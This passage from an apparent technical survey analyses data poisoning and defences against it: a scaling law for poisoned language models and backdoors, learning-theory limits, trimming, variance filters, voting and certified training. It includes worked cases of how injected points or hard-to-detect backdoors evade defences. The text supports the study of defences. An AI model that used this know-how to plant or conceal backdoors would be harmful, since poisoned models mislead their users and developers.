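increase ≈ C × ε^a,

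where ε is the share of the training text that is poisoned. The exponent a was not a whole number. Both a and C changed as training went on, and after a standard amount of training both were higher in larger models.

The exponent should be 2 if the loss is smooth and the poison is always of the same kind, because the clean loss is flat at its minimum. Halder and colleagues prove that such a model generally allows only whole-number powers of ε, so a fractional exponent must come from something less smooth.

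Their explanation involves heavy-tailed data, in which rare but very large values carry much of the information. Suppose a learner estimates an average and caps every value at τ to limit the influence of bad data. If the chance of a clean value above u falls as u^(−q), the cap shifts the clean average by about τ^(−(q−1)). A higher cap keeps more of the clean information but lets the poison shift the average by up to about ετ. The best compromise makes the two shifts equal, so

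τ ≈ ε^(−1/q), and each shift ≈ ε^(1−1/q).

The loss grows with the square of the shift, which gives an exponent of 2 − 2/q, or 4/3 when q = 3. As the tail gets lighter, q increases and the exponent rises back toward 2.

This calculation assumes plenty of clean data for every feature. If each feature has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example can dominate it. The model then gets a small share of the features, proportional to ε, badly wrong, and the exponent becomes q/(q + 2), or 0.6 for q = 3. The exponent determines how much a defender gains by removing poison. Removing 99% of it divides the damage by 10,000 if the exponent is 2, by about 460 if it is 4/3, and by only 16 if it is 0.6.

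Language models don't cap their data in this way. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has a similar effect, because training stops before the model has fully learned the slowest patterns. With longer training, the model learns more of these patterns, but the poison also has more time to act. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters showed the kind of heavy tail that this explanation requires, but the link to language models remains a hypothesis.

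They used more poison than a backdoor needs, and warn that the law may not hold at very low rates. If it did hold, a backdoor from 250 documents would barely show up in ordinary tests. At 0.00016% poison, perplexity on clean text would rise by only about 0.13%, even with an exponent of one half and C = 1.

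## How much can a change of algorithm protect?

No learning algorithm can guarantee complete protection against poisoning. Kearns and Li (1993) proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can guarantee an error below e only if the attacker controls less than e/(1 + e) of the training examples. For an error below 10%, the attacker's share must be below about 9.1%. The limit applies however much data or computing power the learner has.

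The attacker in this result can rewrite both the input and the label of randomly chosen examples. The proof constructs two labeling rules, either of which could be correct, that produce identical training data after the attack. Diochnos gives a simple version with two inputs, u and v. Both rules label u positive, but only one labels v positive. Suppose v makes up 10% of clean examples and the attacker controls 100 of 1,100 training examples. The other 1,000 contain 900 copies of u and 100 copies of v, all correctly labeled. The attacker turns its 100 examples into copies of v with the wrong label. The training data then contains 100 copies of v with each label, whichever rule is correct, so the learner can only guess how to label v. A wrong guess gives an error of 10%.

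The unavoidable error therefore equals the poisoning rate as Suya and colleagues calculate it. If a perfect rule exists, an attack effective by their standard does more damage than this minimum. The three injected points reversed a linear classifier at a poisoning rate of 3%, so nearly all of that damage came from the choice of learner. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that the attacker's share is also essentially a lower bound on the error in several other models of attack, including one in which the attacker picks which examples to corrupt.

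Getting close to the limit is difficult. Kearns and Li showed that, with enough data, a learner choosing from a finite set of rules succeeds by picking the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, provided the attacker's share is below e/4, or 2.5% for an error of 10%. But finding that rule is often impractically slow. The learner also needs much more data near the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the minimum number of examples grows at least in proportion to e/Δ² + d/Δ, where Δ is the distance between the attacker's share and the limit, and d measures the complexity of the set of rules. Halving Δ quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

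Kearns and Li also found a general way to protect fast learners. If a learner needs s clean examples, the defender runs it on many random samples of that size and keeps the model that disagrees least with a large separate sample. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the share of poisoned data this method can tolerate as roughly log(s)/s. For s = 1,000, that share is 0.7%. About one sample in a thousand then contains no poison, so a few thousand runs will probably include a clean one. As in the lethal dose conjecture, a learner that needs less data can tolerate more poison.

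### Capping or trimming the loss

With a convex loss, a point keeps pulling on the model however badly it is fitted. A designer can change this by capping the loss. Suppose each point's hinge loss in the three-point example is capped at 2. The correct weight, w = 1, then has a total loss of 6, while the reversed weight, w = −1/34, still has a total loss of 102.9. The correct weight is now the best solution, but a learner that starts at w = 0 and moves downhill won't reach it. At w = 0 no point has reached the cap, so the injected points still pull slightly harder than the clean ones (102 against 100). The learner moves to −1/34 and stays there.

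Trimming removes the worst-fitting points altogether, as TRIM does for regression:

1. Fit the model to all the training data.
2. Drop a fixed number of points with the largest losses.
3. Refit the model to the remaining points.
4. Choose again from the full training set, and repeat until the choice stops changing.

Dropping points and refitting never raise the loss on the points kept, so the loss eventually stops falling, but the resulting model can still be bad. In the example, the first fit gives w = −1/34, where the injected points have zero loss and each clean point has a loss of about 1.03, so trimming three points removes three clean ones. The injected points' pull of 102 still outweighs the other 97 clean points, so the next fit is the same. If the defender started from a model fitted to a few trusted examples, the injected points would each have a loss of 35 and trimming would remove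 them.

Checking every possible set of points to drop would avoid this problem, but it is practical only for tiny datasets. There are 176,851 ways to drop three points from 103, and more than 10⁵⁷ ways to drop 30 from 1,030. Proda, a defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe, tries many starting points instead. It fits models to random groups of training points, finds the points that each model fits best, refits to those, and keeps the refitted model with the lowest error. In the example, 73% of random groups of ten contain no injected points. If 30% of the data were poisoned, fewer than 3% would contain none.

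Most of these defences also require the defender to know how many points are poisoned, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider unrealistic. Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need this number. It rejects points based on the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and did better than earlier defences against stealthy attacks that used many poisoned points.

### Looking for the variance that poison creates

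ANTIDOTE used medians to limit the effect of extreme traffic measurements. Taking the median of each feature separately works less well as the number of features grows. Suppose the clean data have independent features that each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker contributes 10% of the data, setting every feature of every poisoned point to 1. Each median rises by only about 0.14, but with 10,000 features the estimated centre moves by 0.14 × √10,000 = 14. Discarding distant points doesn't help, because poisoned points and typical clean points both lie about 100 from the true centre.

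However, the poisoned points all lie in the same direction, which makes them stand out. The whole dataset has a variance of about 900 along that direction, while the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues developed robust estimators that use this difference. They find the direction of greatest variance, remove or downweight points far out along it, and repeat until no direction has much more variance than expected.

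This works because poison can't move an average far without adding variance. If poison makes up 10% of the data and its average is a distance D from the clean average, it moves the overall average by 0.1D and adds 0.09D² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the filter stops once the variance is at most 2 in every direction. Then D is at most about 3.5, so the average is off by at most 0.35, whether there are ten features or 10,000.

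The guarantee requires a known limit on how much the clean data vary in any direction, and enough examples to measure that variation reliably. Real data, such as network traffic, often vary a great deal in a few directions, and poisoned examples can go undetected there. An attacker can exploit either the PCA traffic detector's assumption that high-variance directions are normal or this method's assumption that they are suspicious.

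Sever, also by Diakonikolas and colleagues, applies the idea to training. It looks for unusual variation in the training examples' gradients instead of their features, removes the examples responsible, and retrains. This limits how far poisoned examples can shift the average gradient, and therefore how far they can move the model.

In the three-point example, the injected points have no loss under the reversed model, so trimming misses them. But each pulls on the weight with a force of about 33 to balance the clean points, which pull with a force of 1 each. A filter that compared these pulls would easily find the injected points, though it would need a slightly smoothed hinge loss because the slope of the ordinary one jumps exactly where those points lie. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues caution that Sever's guarantees rest on assumptions that usually fail when attackers try to avoid detection.

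### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020) train models on separate parts of the data and take a vote among them, as in the defence that Wang and colleagues tested. Adding one poisoned example affects only one model, provided the rule that assigns examples to parts gives the attacker no way to move other examples.

For example, suppose 1,000 models vote on a message, and 620 call it legitimate while 380 call it spam. Each corrupted model can move one vote from legitimate to spam, which reduces the gap of 240 by two, so fewer than 120 poisoned examples can't change the prediction. With 50,000 training examples, this guarantee covers poisoning of up to about 0.24% of the data. It holds for any kind of model and any kind of poison, including a backdoor trigger if the defender counts the votes on the input with the trigger.

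The drawback is that each model in this example trains on only 50 examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a large loss of accuracy when labels are scarce. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, splitting the labels among 100 models reduced accuracy on clean data to just over 20%. A better training method restored it to between 70% and 80% in most cases. It also increased certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and is guaranteed to keep labelling correctly after a given amount of poisoning. But when an attacker could change both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions were guaranteed to withstand even one change.

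Splitting the training data into fewer parts can be enough when the defender calculates how many label flips each model can withstand, as in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. On CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image could withstand 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it could withstand 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had guarantees for some images after 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500.

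The single model was an SVM with a kernel that imitates a very wide neural network. Its C was so small that every training example received the largest possible α, whatever its label. An attacker therefore can't increase any example's weight, and the score is a sum of the training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the input. If the sum is 100 and no example contributes more than 1, an attacker needs at least 50 flips to bring it to zero, because each flip changes the sum by at most 2.

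A small C can reduce accuracy on clean data, though the study describes its models as still competitive. The guarantees cover only changes to labels and are exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also assume that the inputs are trustworthy, because the models use features learned from all the unlabelled images.

### Guarantees for ordinary training

Training thousands of models takes a lot of computation, so some researchers calculate guarantees for a single model trained in the usual way. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range for each weight instead of one value. At every training step, it calculates how far the permitted poison could move each weight up or down, and widens that weight's range to match. A prediction is guaranteed if it stays the same for every combination of weights within the final ranges.

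Suppose the learner limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, uses batches of 100, and moves each weight by 0.1 times the average gradient. One poisoned example per batch can then change each step by up to 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.002. Over 1,000 steps, the range of possible values for each weight extends by at least 2 in each direction, and by more once uncertainty about the weights makes the gradients uncertain too. With batches of 10,000, it extends by at least 0.02. The method therefore gives better guarantees with large batches and short training.

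The calculation usually less than doubles the training time. On MNIST it took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours to train 3,000 models for a vote. But voting gave stronger guarantees in every case tested. The calculated ranges for the weights are too wide because the method assumes that the poisoned examples shift every weight as far as possible at once, which no single set of examples could do. In a test with 128 training points and one flipped label, the ranges for ten weights had a total width of 339.7. An exact calculation reduced this to 15.3 but took 54 minutes instead of about two seconds.

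The fast method can still give useful guarantees when training changes only part of a model. Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network to recognise a kind of abnormality in retinal scans that was missing from its earlier training. Even with wrong labels on up to about 20% of the new examples in each batch, the retrained network was guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the original.

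*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives both the worst possible attack and an exact guarantee. The problem is NP-hard in general, and the researchers have solved it only for small linear models. The result also applies to just one random starting point and one order of the training data, both of which the attacker is assumed to know.

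### Does protection have to cost accuracy?

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that protection against poisoning necessarily makes a model worse at fitting data. The theory uses kernel ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights, as a stand-in for wide neural networks. It assumes that m poisoned examples form a tight cluster with the same false label, and that they dominate the model's response to the trigger. With a Gaussian kernel and a triggered input close to the cluster, the poison changes the score in proportion to

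m/(c + m),

where c is the strength of the penalty times the number of training examples. If c = 10, ten poisoned examples achieve half of the maximum effect and 90 achieve nine tenths of it.

Granziol also proves that such a backdoor can be hard to detect. Some detectors look for directions in which a small change to the input has an unusually large effect. If the triggered input lies a distance r from the poison and the kernel has width ℓ, the poison adds a squared slope of r²/ℓ⁴ times the squared change in score. With ℓ = 1 and r = 0.1, the added squared slope is a hundredth of the squared change. The poison can therefore have almost its full effect while leaving the score nearly flat around the trigger.

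The defence, which is closely related to adversarial training, penalises the model for how sharply its loss changes with the input. Granziol proves that increasing this penalty always makes the model fit its training labels less closely. Some of those labels are false, so a looser fit is partly the purpose of the defence, and it doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on new data. The theorem covers only this penalty, so it doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that no defence can eliminate poisoning without reducing what a model can represent.

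The experiments show a loss of accuracy. Granziol trained deep networks on small photographs, 2% of which were poisoned with a trigger. All values in the table are percentages.

| Penalty | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85 | 82.10 | 84.19 | 88.18 |
| 30,000 | 79.18 | 71.96 | 82.28 | 81.99 |
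| 100,000 | 75.17 | 6.63 | 79.05 | 70.68 |

With 90 passes over the data, raising the penalty from the lowest to the highest value nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Granziol suggests that longer training improves this trade-off, but the table only weakly supports this. Longer training raised accuracy by 1.4 points when attack success was about 82%, but not at all when it was about 71%. With the highest penalty, longer training recovered 3.9 points of accuracy but also brought the backdoor back.

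Other defences also have drawbacks. Trimming discards unusual clean examples along with the poison. If Feldman's argument about rare cases is right, this can lower accuracy when those examples are useful. Voting leaves each model with less training data.

But some changes have improved accuracy and robustness together. The better training method for Cora-ML did so, though the models it started from were very inaccurate. Robust splits made some decision trees both more accurate and harder to fool. When Suya and colleagues used better features to tell trucks from ships, poisoning did less damage. These results suggest that part of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from poor features or wasteful use of data.

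More training data helps if the attacker can submit only a fixed number of examples. When models that each train on 50 examples vote on a prediction, doubling the training set doubles the number of models, so a prediction with the same percentage split of votes can withstand about twice as many poisoned examples. If the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the clean data, the extra data doesn't help, because the share of poisoned examples the prediction can withstand stays the same.

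Better features can help even when the attacker's share is fixed, because Kearns and Li's proof requires both possible rules to be plausible. If the features showed that v closely resembles u, a learner could assume the two have the same label and ignore the conflicting copies of v. It would make no errors if the assumption were true, but would get v wrong every time if it were false.
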